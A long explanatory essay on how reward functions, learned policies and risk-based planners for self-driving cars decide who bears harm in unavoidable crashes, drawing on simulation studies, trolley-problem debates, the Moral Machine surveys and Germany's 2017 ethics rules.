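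When a simulation ends at the first collision, the car loses the same future reward whether it scrapes a bollard or kills someone, although ending the drive is reasonable after a serious crash on a public road. The policy also learns nothing about what happens after the first impact, so a car that bounces off a barrier into a cyclist gets the same score as one that comes to rest against it.

Explicit penalties are often flat too. Li and Okhrin's reward adds 25 points for arriving, and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, at any speed. Touching a cyclist at walking pace is therefore penalized more than driving into another car at 60 km/h. Li and Okhrin partly correct for this with a separate measure of expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each collision by a harm estimate that rises with impact speed. But training only keeps the total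 of this measure, averaged over many drives, below a limit. Since expected harm is near zero in ordinary driving, a policy can stay within the limit and still choose badly in a rare emergency.

A flat penalty for hitting someone gives the oddest results when the car is certain to do so. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, the car hits her at about 20 mph even if it brakes hard. If the penalty is 1,000 points for hitting her at any speed and 5 for harsh braking, the car loses 1,005 points if it brakes and 1,000 if it doesn't, so the highest-scoring choice is to hit her at 30 mph. A real policy would probably still brake, because braking prevents a crash in most of the situations it trained on and the network is likely to generalise from them. However, its developers would be relying on that generalisation rather than on the reward.

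### A choice that flips

Suppose a car will scrape a wall whether it brakes or swerves. If it brakes, it has a 0.60 chance of hitting a pedestrian, with a harm of 10 on some agreed scale. If it swerves, it has a 0.55 chance of hitting a cyclist, with a harm of 11. The expected harm is 0.60 × 10 = 6.0 for braking and 0.55 × 11 = 6.05 for swerving, so a car that minimises expected harm brakes. If the estimated chance of hitting the pedestrian were 0.61, the expected harm of braking would be 6.1 and the car would swerve.

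| Chance of hitting the pedestrian | Expected harm if the car brakes | Expected harm if it swerves | Choice by expected harm | Choice under a flat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 6.05 | Brake | Swerve |
| 0.61 | 6.10 | 6.05 | Swerve | Swerve |

A change of one percentage point in the car's estimate changes both the manoeuvre and the victim. The switch happens at 0.605, and no sensor or prediction model can estimate how likely a pedestrian is to make a given move in the next second to within half a percentage point. If the car's estimates scatter around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.03, it will swerve in about 43% of emergencies that are the same in every relevant way.

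A learned policy doesn't usually do this calculation, but there is still a boundary between the inputs that make it brake and those that make it swerve. Because crash states are rare and their value estimates are poor, the boundary may be far from 0.605 and may differ between training runs.

The flip hardly changes total harm, since choosing the worse option adds 0.05 to an expected harm of about 6, which is less than 1%. Training on total harm therefore does almost nothing to make the policy consistent in these cases. But the flip makes a large difference to the two people involved, because the pedestrian's risk falls from 0.61 to zero and the cyclist's rises from zero to 0.55.

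The flat penalty leads to the same choice in both rows because the choice depends only on how 0.60 or 0.61 compares with 0.55. It is more stable only because it ignores severity. If the cyclist's harm were 100 instead of 11, swerving would have an expected harm of 55, but a car trained on the flat penalty would still swerve.

### Three vehicles in a line

Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, trained policies for a crash in which the only choice is how hard to brake. Three vehicles drive in a line at about 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the first brakes as hard as it can. The other two receive this information by radio. The last vehicle also brakes as hard as it can, starting after 0.8 seconds. The policy controls the middle vehicle from 0.5 seconds onwards. If the middle vehicle brakes too gently, it will hit the one in front, and if it brakes too hard, the one behind will hit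 it.

The study calculates harm from the masses $m$ of the two vehicles in a collision and from $\Delta v$, the difference between their speeds at impact:

$$H_{\text{front}} = \frac{m_{\text{rear}}}{m_{\text{front}}+m_{\text{rear}}}\,\Delta v^2 \qquad H_{\text{rear}} = \frac{m_{\text{front}}}{m_{\text{front}}+m_{\text{rear}}}\,\Delta v^2$$

If the last vehicle (5.9 tonnes) runs into the middle one (5.5 tonnes) with a speed difference of 4 m/s, the middle vehicle's harm is 8.3 and the last one's is 7.7. The total, 16, is the square of the speed difference. The masses affect only how that total is divided between the two vehicles, with the lighter one bearing more.

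The reward subtracts a weighted $\Delta v^2$ for each collision. It also penalises jerky braking and getting too close to either neighbour, and adds a bonus if nobody crashes. When two vehicles collide, the simulator works out their new speeds and continues, so the policy can learn from a second impact.

#### Two algorithms, one reward

Wang and colleagues trained two policies with standard algorithms, one with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Xiaomi also used for DriveRL, and the other with soft actor-critic (SAC). They then compared the policies in two scenarios.

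| | Gap ahead of the middle vehicle | Gap behind it | Speeds, front to back | What the two policies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 10 m | 8 m | 20, 18, 20 m/s | Much the same |
| Scenario 2 | 5 m | 9 m | 22, 18, 20 m/s | PPO protected the gap behind, SAC the gap ahead |

In the second scenario, the PPO policy first sped up towards the braking vehicle in front, then braked as hard as it could. The SAC policy slowed down for most of the way. Both had learned from the same reward with the same settings.

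They may have agreed in one case and not in the other because of how much room the middle vehicle had to stop. In the study's main tests, the vehicles at the front and back can brake at 6 m/s². If the same limits and delays applied here and nobody crashed, those two vehicles would stop with 2 metres to spare for the middle one in Scenario 1 and 5 metres in Scenario 2. The middle vehicle would then have only one place to stop in Scenario 1 but some choice in Scenario 2, where the reward differs little from one end of the space to the other.

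On these numbers, the middle vehicle could have stopped safely in both scenarios, so the two policies probably differed over where to leave a margin, not whom to hit. The difference would matter more if the 5 metres shrank to zero. A policy that tends to stop near the front of the space would then be more likely to hit the vehicle ahead, and one that tends to stop near the back would be more likely to be hit from behind, even though nobody wrote either tendency into the reward.

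The difference likely comes from the algorithms. SAC trains two prediction networks and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating returns, whereas PPO as used here has only one. How estimates are combined can change them considerably. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained ten such networks on a simulated bus-control task. When training used the lowest of the ten estimates, the predicted returns were too low by 673 points on average. When it used the mean, they were too high by 16, and the buses performed better in all three runs. Neither study shows that this caused the difference between the two braking policies.

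#### Results over 10,000 random cases

Wang and colleagues then generated 10,000 emergencies with speeds of 18 to 22 m/s and gaps of 5 to 10 metres, which put the vehicles only a quarter to half a second apart. They chose such small gaps because they expected learning to help most there.

The study compared four ways of braking. In the simplest, the middle vehicle brakes as hard as possible. The second, an earlier method, uses a formula to calculate the total harm for every constant rate of braking and picks the rate with the least harm. The other two are hybrids, one using the SAC policy and the other the PPO policy. Each runs its policy through a model of the next few seconds and uses the policy's braking only if the predicted harm is no higher than with the formula's choice.

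| Middle vehicle's strategy | Cases with a collision | Average harm per case | Harm per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake as hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Formula | 85.2% | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 | 9.4 |

(The last column is the average harm divided by the share of cases with a collision.)

Braking as hard as possible did worst by a wide margin. The middle vehicle can brake hardest, at 7 m/s², and starts braking 0.3 seconds before the vehicle behind, so under full braking it is likely to be hit hard from the rear. Hard braking in lane is still a sensible default when the danger is a pedestrian ahead, but these results show that it can make a crash worse when a heavy vehicle is following closely.

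The hybrids reduced harm by about 83% compared with full braking, and the formula by about 71%. Most of the hybrids' advantage came from avoiding crashes altogether. The SAC hybrid crashed in 2,624 fewer cases than the formula, so at least that many of the formula's crashes were avoidable. The formula covers only constant braking, whereas a policy can brake gently and then hard, or speed up first. A guard that checked only constant braking would have classified those crashes as unavoidable.

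#### Fewer crashes, more harm

In a separate test of 5,000 cases, Wang and colleagues used a PPO policy whose training they had stopped too early, to see what would happen if a poor policy reached the road.

| Strategy | Cases with a collision | Average harm per case | Harm per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85.3% | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Undertrained policy alone | 74.7% | 12.2 | 16.4 |
| Hybrid of the two | 59.9% | 7.4 | 12.3 |

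The undertrained policy crashed less often than the formula but did more harm overall, because its crashes were about 42% worse on average. Harm grows with the square of the speed difference, so one impact at 8 m/s counts as much as four at 4 m/s. The formula always gives the gentlest crash possible with constant braking. The policy could vary its braking, which let it avoid some crashes that the formula could not, but in situations it hadn't yet learned to handle, nothing limited how bad its mistakes could be.

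The hybrid did better than either the formula or the policy alone. A case without a crash has zero harm, so when only one method avoids the crash, the hybrid should pick that method. The formula avoided 737 crashes, the policy avoided 1,263 and the hybrid avoided 2,005. Taken at face value, these figures mean the two methods avoided almost entirely different crashes, which is why combining them helped so much. But choosing between the two methods could have avoided at most 2,000 crashes, the sum of their separate totals, so the three tests can't have matched exactly.

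Better training seems to have made crashes less harmful but not less frequent. The hybrid crashed in 59.9% of cases with the undertrained policy and 59.7% with the fully trained PPO policy, while harm per crash fell from 12.3 to 9.4. This comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different speed ranges.

The hybrid works like a runtime guard, except that it can rank two harmful options where an ordinary guard would reject both. Wang and colleagues describe it as provably safe, but they can guarantee only that it will do no more harm than the formula if the hybrid's model of the next few seconds is right.

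Because this study was run entirely in simulation, both neighbouring vehicles behaved exactly as the model predicted. The vehicles moved along a single line, so none could swerve. The middle vehicle received its messages late but without errors, and it had its neighbours' exact speeds, positions and braking limits. A real driver behind might brake late, change lanes or drive a car that sends no messages.

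The victims in the study were also vehicles, weighing 4.5 to 5.9 tonnes. Squared speed difference is a reasonable proxy for damage in a rear-end collision, but it doesn't account for how many people are on board or whether they are wearing seat belts. It would be a poor measure of harm to a pedestrian, who can die at a speed that would only dent a van. The study is therefore good evidence that a learned policy can lower total harm in a simple emergency and that its choices can depend on the training algorithm, but it doesn't show how such a policy would choose between a pedestrian and a cyclist.

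### Does the policy choose a victim?

The middle vehicle's policy chooses a victim in one sense, because its command decides who is hit. But a person making that choice has some idea of who the victims are and could have weighed them differently, and the policy has no equivalent of this. Its reward added up squared speed differences, and which vehicle was damaged was a by-product of the braking that scored best.

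Whether a policy responds to who is at risk depends partly on its reward. Li and Okhrin's reward subtracts more for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist than for hitting a vehicle, so training encourages their policy to treat them differently. A flat penalty doesn't encourage this, though a policy could still learn to treat them differently by accident, for instance if the simulated pedestrians moved more slowly than the cyclists and were easier to avoid.

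Developers can test in simulation whether a policy responds to the kind of person in the road. They can keep the positions and speeds the same, replace the pedestrian with a cyclist and run the policy again. If the manoeuvre changes, the policy is responding to that difference; otherwise it is responding to the geometry, at least in that scene. Neither result shows that the policy weighs one person against another in the way a human might.

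Describing a policy's crash choices as moral preferences is risky, as *The Ethical Decision Head* shows. Its policy picks one of three manoeuvres in written scenarios where braking can't prevent a crash. Swerving left minimises casualties in 100 of the 200 scenarios, keeping straight on in 60 and swerving right in 40. When the team trained the policy on human judgements of which manoeuvre was more ethical, it never swerved left. It chose the manoeuvre that minimises casualties in 42.5% of the test scenarios, probably fewer than if it had swerved left every time. When the team trained it on a hand-written reward instead, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

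The study concludes that people reward self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the policy learned this from them accurately. That may be part of the explanation, but a dislike of swerving would not by itself explain why the policy swerves right and never left. The study also reports that the learned reward levelled off while performance on the casualty measure kept falling, and attributes this to overfitting to noise in the human judgements, which came from only two people. The policy's failure to swerve left could easily be a training fault that happens to resemble a moral view.

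### Explaining one crash afterwards

After a crash, investigators may want to know whether the car was steering towards the person it hit or merely failed to miss them. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to measure this. They build a Markov decision process of the scene and calculate three probabilities of the event in question: $P_\pi$ under the car's actual policy, $P_{\max}$ under the policy that makes it most likely, and $P_{\min}$ under the policy that makes it least likely. From these they calculate an intention quotient and a scope of agency:

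$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}} \qquad \sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}$$

The quotient $\rho$ is 1 if the car did everything it could to bring the event about and 0 if it did everything it could to prevent it. The scope $\sigma$ measures how much difference the car could make. If the scope is small, the quotient means little, because any policy would have produced nearly the same result.

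Their test case is a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck has blocked its view. In the moments before the crash, the quotient averaged 0.73, but the scope averaged only 0.18, below the 0.5 they required, so they generated similar scenes by varying the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. With 21 scenes, the scope reached 0.5 and the quotient was about 0.85, above their threshold of 0.75. They took this as evidence that the car had acted to hit the pedestrian. They also ran two other policies through the original scene. One had a quotient of 0.14, which points to an accident. The other stayed around 0.53 even after 100 scenes, and they reached no verdict on it.

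The original crash alone wasn't enough to tell the three policies apart. Investigators who have only a recording of the crash have the same problem, and they need access to the policy itself to learn more.

The method can't be applied to an unavoidable collision if the event is "the car crashes", because $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are then both 1 and the scope is zero. Investigators have to ask about a particular victim instead. In the braking-or-swerving example, the car has a 0.60 chance of hitting the pedestrian if it brakes and no chance if it swerves. The quotient for braking is therefore 0.60/0.60 = 1, with a scope of 0.60, which would count as evidence of intent to hit the pedestrian. Swerving would count as evidence of intent to hit the cyclist, even though the car was minimising expected harm in both cases.

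The verdict also depends on which alternatives investigators include. If accelerating is a third option and would give a 0.90 chance of hitting the pedestrian, the quotient for braking falls to 0.67, which is inconclusive. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use "intention" only to mean the outcome a policy plans towards, and they claim only incomplete evidence of it because nobody knows what the policy assumes about the world. The method is probably most useful for the seconds before a collision becomes unavoidable, when the car could still have slowed down and had a real chance to protect everyone. A high quotient at that stage is much harder to excuse.

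It also needs an accurate model of the scene and a policy simple enough to analyse within that model. The model in the test case had about 120,000 states, even though the car had only three actions and moved at up to 5 m/s. Cano Córdoba and colleagues left reinforcement-learning policies in harder settings to future work.

Investigators can also ask narrower questions about how the car's software would have behaved. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) describes a method in which an investigator picks a critical moment, describes a set of alternative scenes and names a behaviour, such as braking. A solver then checks whether the program would have behaved that way in all of them, and can return a counterexample if not. This method suits a program whose possible paths the solver can list, but is much harder to apply to a large neural network. For a network, investigators can replay the recorded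 inputs with small changes, if the company has kept the recording and the exact version of the software.

Such a replay might show that the car would have swerved if it had estimated the pedestrian's risk at 0.61 instead of 0.60. That would correctly explain the decision, but it would be little comfort to her family and couldn't justify how the reward weighed her injury against the cyclist's.

A hybrid like the one Wang and colleagues built would leave a better record. Before it acts, it predicts the harm from the policy's braking and from the formula's, and a company could store both predictions. Investigators could then see which option the car rejected and how far apart the predictions were, and compare the prediction for the chosen option with what happened. They still wouldn't know why the policy proposed to speed up before braking.

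## Deciding who may bear the harm

If a company stored its car's predictions, it could show after a crash that the car had preferred an expected harm of 6.0 to one of 6.05. It would still have to defend the way the car compared one person's injury with another's. Developers and lawmakers have roughly three ways to settle this in advance:

- They can prescribe a rule for unavoidable crashes, such as hitting as few people as possible.
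- They can adopt a formula that spreads risk among road users all the time, in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies.
- They can require the car to drive lawfully and brake for whatever is in its path, without comparing possible victims at all.

Much of the debate over these options is now about trolley cases, because they seem to provide the rule that the first option requires.

### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

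*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) described six online surveys of about 1,900 US residents. In the first, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

Participants were much less keen to own such a car. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a family member to minimise casualties. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 when they imagined that the government had imposed such a law, compared with 59 without it.

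Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person does best by riding in a protective car while everyone else rides in self-sacrificing ones. They warn that regulation could lead to more deaths by discouraging buyers. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and a self-sacrifice rule would prevent another 5. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 1,000 years to save as many lives as were lost to the delay.

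In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) writes that a Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. The statement caused an outcry, and he later took it back.

These surveys are good evidence that people judge differently as citizens and as buyers, but weaker evidence of what people will do. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that attitudes at the start of a new public issue may not last. Many people now ride in Waymo's cars without knowing what the car would do in such a case. The surveys also described scenarios in which death was certain. Steering a car with seat belts and airbags into a wall at town speeds would usually mean a risk of injury, a smaller sacrifice than the one participants refused.

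### The Moral Machine

The same research team then ran a far larger study, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018). Its website showed pairs of cartoons in which a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone, and visitors chose who should die. The cartoons varied in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. The team collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

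The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. The strength of these preferences and the weight people gave to obeying traffic law varied between countries.

The team justified this research by arguing, as Nyholm quotes them, that even a solution ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. That is a good reason to find out what the public would object to, but not to copy the answers into a reward function. Visitors to the website selected themselves, and they judged pictures with known outcomes and traits that a car often could not detect. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a 2023 review of such surveys, found that answers depend heavily on how a dilemma is framed. Few results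 held across different surveys and settings, but two that did were preferences for saving more lives and for saving people who are obeying the law.

### What an unreal case can show

The best philosophical defence of trolley cases is that an unrealistic case can isolate one moral factor and show whether it makes a difference. This defence doesn't rely on surveys or on such crashes ever happening. Keeling (2019) makes it in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* by comparing trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which assumes particles without size but still describes how pressure, volume and temperature affect each other in many real gases.

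Keeling uses a hypothetical case to challenge De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez's remark that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians. The car could instead accelerate into the motorcyclist, which would kill him but deflect the motorcycle and leave the crowd unharmed. Ramming him causes the least harm, but Keeling thinks braking is permissible. If so, something besides the amount of harm matters, such as whether the car does the harm or allows it to happen.

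This philosophical dispute bears directly on how engineers write a reward. A reward that subtracted all the harm in the scene would favour ramming the motorcyclist, while one that penalised only the car's own collisions would favour braking. Li and Okhrin's reward and PerlAD's are of the second kind, so their designers have taken a side, perhaps without noticing.

The example is less damaging to De Freitas and colleagues than Keeling suggests, because they called avoiding harm the main goal, not the only one. They also argued that studying trolley dilemmas is very unlikely to lead to better driving systems, and Keeling agrees. The comparison with the gas law is also limited, because physicists know when the law becomes unreliable, having measured how far real gases depart from the ideal, but nobody has measured how far a judgement about a trolley carries over to a wet road with a half-hidden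 cyclist.

### Does the choice ever arise?

Engineers tend to reply that the situation is too rare to matter. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*, it can arise only if the driver notices the danger in time to consider another path, the only other path also leads to a fatal collision, and there is still time to steer into it. A self-driving car should face this situation even less often than a human driver, because it reacts faster and is never drunk or distracted.

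According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026), David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, regards the trolley problem as a myth because in theory a self-driving car could never get into a position where it can't prevent an accident. Caradisiac seems to doubt this.

The theory holds only if the car drives extremely slowly. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, a car that could always stop for someone stepping out 2 metres ahead would have to pass every parked van at about 8 mph. Even then, it couldn't control what other drivers do. In an example Keeling discusses, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either hit the bus or hit the side of the bridge. Twohig's view makes sense as a design goal, and a car designed this way will face fewer dilemmas, though not necessarily none.

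The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a subtler version of the objection, which Keeling also discusses. He argues that a car with enough control to make a meaningful choice is probably moving slowly enough to stop. This is often true in towns. At 60 mph, though, the car in the earlier braking example can't stop for an obstacle 40 metres ahead but can still steer around it, and whether it should depends on who is in the next lane.

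Because such cases are rare, developers have good reason to spend most of their effort on other problems. If one arose every 100 million rides, a fleet giving half a million rides a week would meet one about every four years, and ordinary crashes would do far more harm in the meantime. Developers still have to decide who may bear the harm, because the car's software will output some command when such a case occurs.

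### Risk, blame and a long series of decisions

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made a different objection in 2016. They argued that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes, and that trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility. The people on the tracks in a trolley case are usually equally innocent, but in real traffic one person may have caused the danger by driving recklessly while another took every precaution. The philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both think this can make it fair for the reckless person to bear more of the risk.

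On risk, Keeling argues that a car can't calculate the expected value of an action until someone has decided how good or bad each outcome is, and that trolley cases help with that decision before probabilities are considered. This is right, and it matches how a reward function works, but a trolley case normally produces only a ranking, such as five deaths being worse than one. Calculating expected value also requires a number for how much worse. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 2% chance of killing a pedestrian and another has a 60% chance of breaking the passenger's leg. The car should accept the second only if a death counts for more than 30 times as much as a broken leg. Almost everyone would agree that the death is worse, but that ranking doesn't establish whether it is more than 30 times worse.

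Keeling's reply to the objection about blame is similar. He says that harm is no less relevant because other facts are morally relevant too, so trolley cases can supply part of the answer. Nyholm has since moved close to this view. He now recommends using trolley cases as one method among several, partly because working out how they differ from real crashes shows what matters in real ones.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to the trolley problem on technical grounds. A car that learns by reward makes a long sequence of decisions with incomplete information, so it never faces the single moment of choice that the trolley problem describes. To learn what to do in a trolley case, it would need to practise on hundreds or thousands of them, and its designers would first have to specify the right outcome, which philosophers haven't agreed on. Surveys can't settle the question, because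 they report what people think, not what is right, and experiments on choice under uncertainty show that people's preferences are often inconsistent.

As Roff says, training can't discover the correct moral view. But designers only have to score the outcomes, not specify the right manoeuvre for every dilemma. Roff accepts that this scoring involves value judgements and wants engineers to be open about them, so Roff and Keeling disagree fairly little in practice. Keeling also concedes that nobody should program a car with a list of trolley cases and their answers. He calls the objection to such "collision optimisation algorithms" decisive, because a real car has only uncertain information about how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive.

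### The last second and the minute before it

The third option, in which the car just brakes, avoids most of these difficulties. Nyholm reports an argument by Rebecca Davnall that a car in working order will always do best to brake hard when something is within its braking distance. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on moral grounds for a similar policy, under which a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He thinks even people who would divert the trolley should accept this, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are divided on the road.

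Full braking doesn't always do the least harm. In the three-vehicle braking study, it did the most harm of the four strategies because a heavy vehicle was close behind. Lawlor's position is easier to defend as a rule about whom the car may endanger, because it protects people who weren't involved and doesn't require the car to compare victims.

It also doesn't address most of the problem. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that self-driving cars distribute risk in regular traffic, whether or not anyone intends it, and that "hitting the brakes" doesn't get rid of the question. On a 500-metre street with parked vans on both sides, driving at 30 mph instead of 25 saves the passenger about 7 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the extra speed roughly doubles the impact speed. The pedestrian therefore bears more risk so that the passenger can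 save time. Choosing how much room to leave when passing a cyclist involves a similar trade-off.

This reply refutes the claim that cars never have to decide who bears a risk. It gives less support to trolley cases, because they don't help answer the everyday question of how much risk is worth taking to save a few seconds. The second and third options therefore work better together. Developers could use a formula to set speed and clearance during ordinary driving, and a simple braking rule for the last second before a collision, when the car's estimates are least reliable.

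### A planner that adds up five principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote such a formula and published the code. Their planner doesn't learn to drive from rewards. At each step it generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each path creates for every road user, and follows the path with the lowest penalty score. A neural network predicts where other road users will go.

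The planner measures each person's risk as expected harm, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes that person's speed:

$$\Delta v_A = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses of the two road users, and $u$ is their relative speed at impact, which depends on their speeds and the angle between their directions of travel. If an 1,800 kg car and a 90 kg cyclist collide at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. The team fitted a curve to US crash records to convert this change into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. They deliberately left age, sex and other personal characteristics out of the model.

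The first of the five principles is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a path above this limit only if no better kind of path is available. In normal driving it also considers comfort and progress, but in an emergency it drops both and minimises

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The $w$ terms are weights, and each $J$ stands for one of the other principles:

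- $J_B$ is the average risk to all road users, so it favours the lowest total.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it favours equal shares.
- $J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1. It favours protecting the worst-off person.
- $J_R$ discounts part of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

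Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which considers only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran 2,000 simulated scenarios and weighted the principles equally, leaving out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much less. In the crashes that occurred, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical and selfish planners, although there were few crashes to compare.

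That principle is also the hardest to get right, because the car can't tell why a pedestrian has run into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the person may be careless or may be fleeing from an attacker.

### Lowest total harm against the worst-off person

Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car can either brake in its lane or steer into a parked van. If it brakes, it has a 30% chance of hitting her, with a harm of 0.8. If it steers into the van, it has a 90% chance of a crash that injures its passenger, with a harm of 0.3. Nobody else is at risk.

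| Option | Person at risk | Probability | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Pedestrian | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Steer into the van | Passenger | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

Braking has the lower total risk, but steering protects the worst-off person because it reduces the worst possible harm from 0.8 to 0.3. This assumes that the worst-off person is the one who could suffer the greatest harm. If "worst-off" instead meant the person facing the highest risk, that would be the passenger, at 0.27, and the car should brake.

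The planner has to resolve the conflict numerically. With all the weights set to 1 and the responsibility term left out, its formula gives the following costs.

| Power $\gamma$ | People in view | Cost of braking | Cost of steering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.160 | 0.705 | Steer |
| 20 | 2 | 0.372 | 0.405 | Brake |
| 20 | 10 | 0.084 | 0.081 | Steer |

In the first row, the worst-harm term determines the choice because it ignores probability and is therefore much larger than the other terms. Geisslinger and colleagues added the power $\gamma$ to shrink it. When only the pedestrian and the passenger are considered, the choice switches to braking once $\gamma$ reaches about 14. Setting $\gamma$ to 13 or 14 can therefore change who gets hurt, although no ethical theory favors either value.

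In the third row, eight more people have come into view across the street, none of them in danger. They reduce the average risk and the average difference in risk but don't affect the worst harm, so the balance between the principles shifts and the car steers into the van. It is hard to think of a moral reason why safe bystanders should change the outcome. Developers could avoid this by counting only the people whom at least one option puts at risk.

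Blame can reverse the result again. If the planner held the pedestrian half responsible for stepping out, the cost of braking in the third row would fall to about 0.072 and the car would brake. (This calculation averages $J_R$ in the same way as $J_B$. The published formula for $J_R$ is a plain sum, which could make a responsible person's risk reduce the cost.)

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights for society to agree on, and think different countries may choose differently. Their formula at least makes disagreement about the weights visible, since anyone can change a weight and see which decisions change.

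### Training a policy on the same principles

Li and Okhrin took the harm model and three of the principles (average risk, equality and worst harm) and used them to train a policy. The policy chooses a target speed and position in the lane, and conventional controllers carry them out. To keep the average harm cost $D(\pi)$ below a limit $\eta$, they trained the policy $\pi$ to solve

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\left[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta)\right]$$

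where $J(\pi)$ is the ordinary expected return. The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a price on harm. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is within it. The designers therefore don't have to say how many seconds of delay a given risk is worth, but they do have to choose the limit, which indirectly fixes the price.

Training used 1,300 recorded street scenes, and testing used 75 others. The table gives average risks on the test scenes. For the two policies that had a limit, the figures are for the strictest setting.

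| Harm cost used in training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Harm to the car only ("selfish") | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Harm to everyone ("ethical") | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Both policies trained with a harm cost were much safer for other people than the one without. In one scene with heavy oncoming traffic, the policy without a harm cost tried to squeeze past a cyclist, while the ethical policy stayed behind.

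Most of the improvement came from penalising harm at all. The selfish policy cut the risk to others by 75% and the ethical one by 82%, a small difference compared with the variation in the results. This is plausible, because in ordinary traffic a car that avoids being hit also avoids hitting people. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about conflicts of interest, where protecting the passenger endangers somebody else. Li and Okhrin suggest that considering others also made the car itself safer. It did at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest limit the selfish policy had the lower risk to the car (0.025 against 0.031).

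When Li and Okhrin weakened the system by removing the part of the network that remembers earlier moments, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish version did (0.213 against 0.158 at the strictest limit). Both versions had the cost functions their designers intended. Training with a fair formula therefore doesn't guarantee fair driving, and someone has to measure what the policy learned.

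Because the planner calculates its costs while driving, an engineer can see which principle determined a manoeuvre and can change a weight overnight. Li and Okhrin's system uses the formula only during training, so changing a weight means retraining the policy. However, the policy can account for consequences further ahead than the planner can, because it has learned from the results of whole sequences of actions.

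### What the law requires

These weights and limits are open to dispute, and Himmelreich concludes that society needs a political compromise more than a moral theory. John Harris, another critic of the Moral Machine, prefers slow legal deliberation to gut reactions to cartoon scenarios. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the result, but points out that a majority can endorse something immoral. The preference for sparing the young, which German law rules out, may be an example.

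In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above property and animals. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental constitution, and they forbid offsetting one victim against another. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but said that people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who don't. It thought that genuine dilemmas depend too heavily on the particular situation to have a standard answer.

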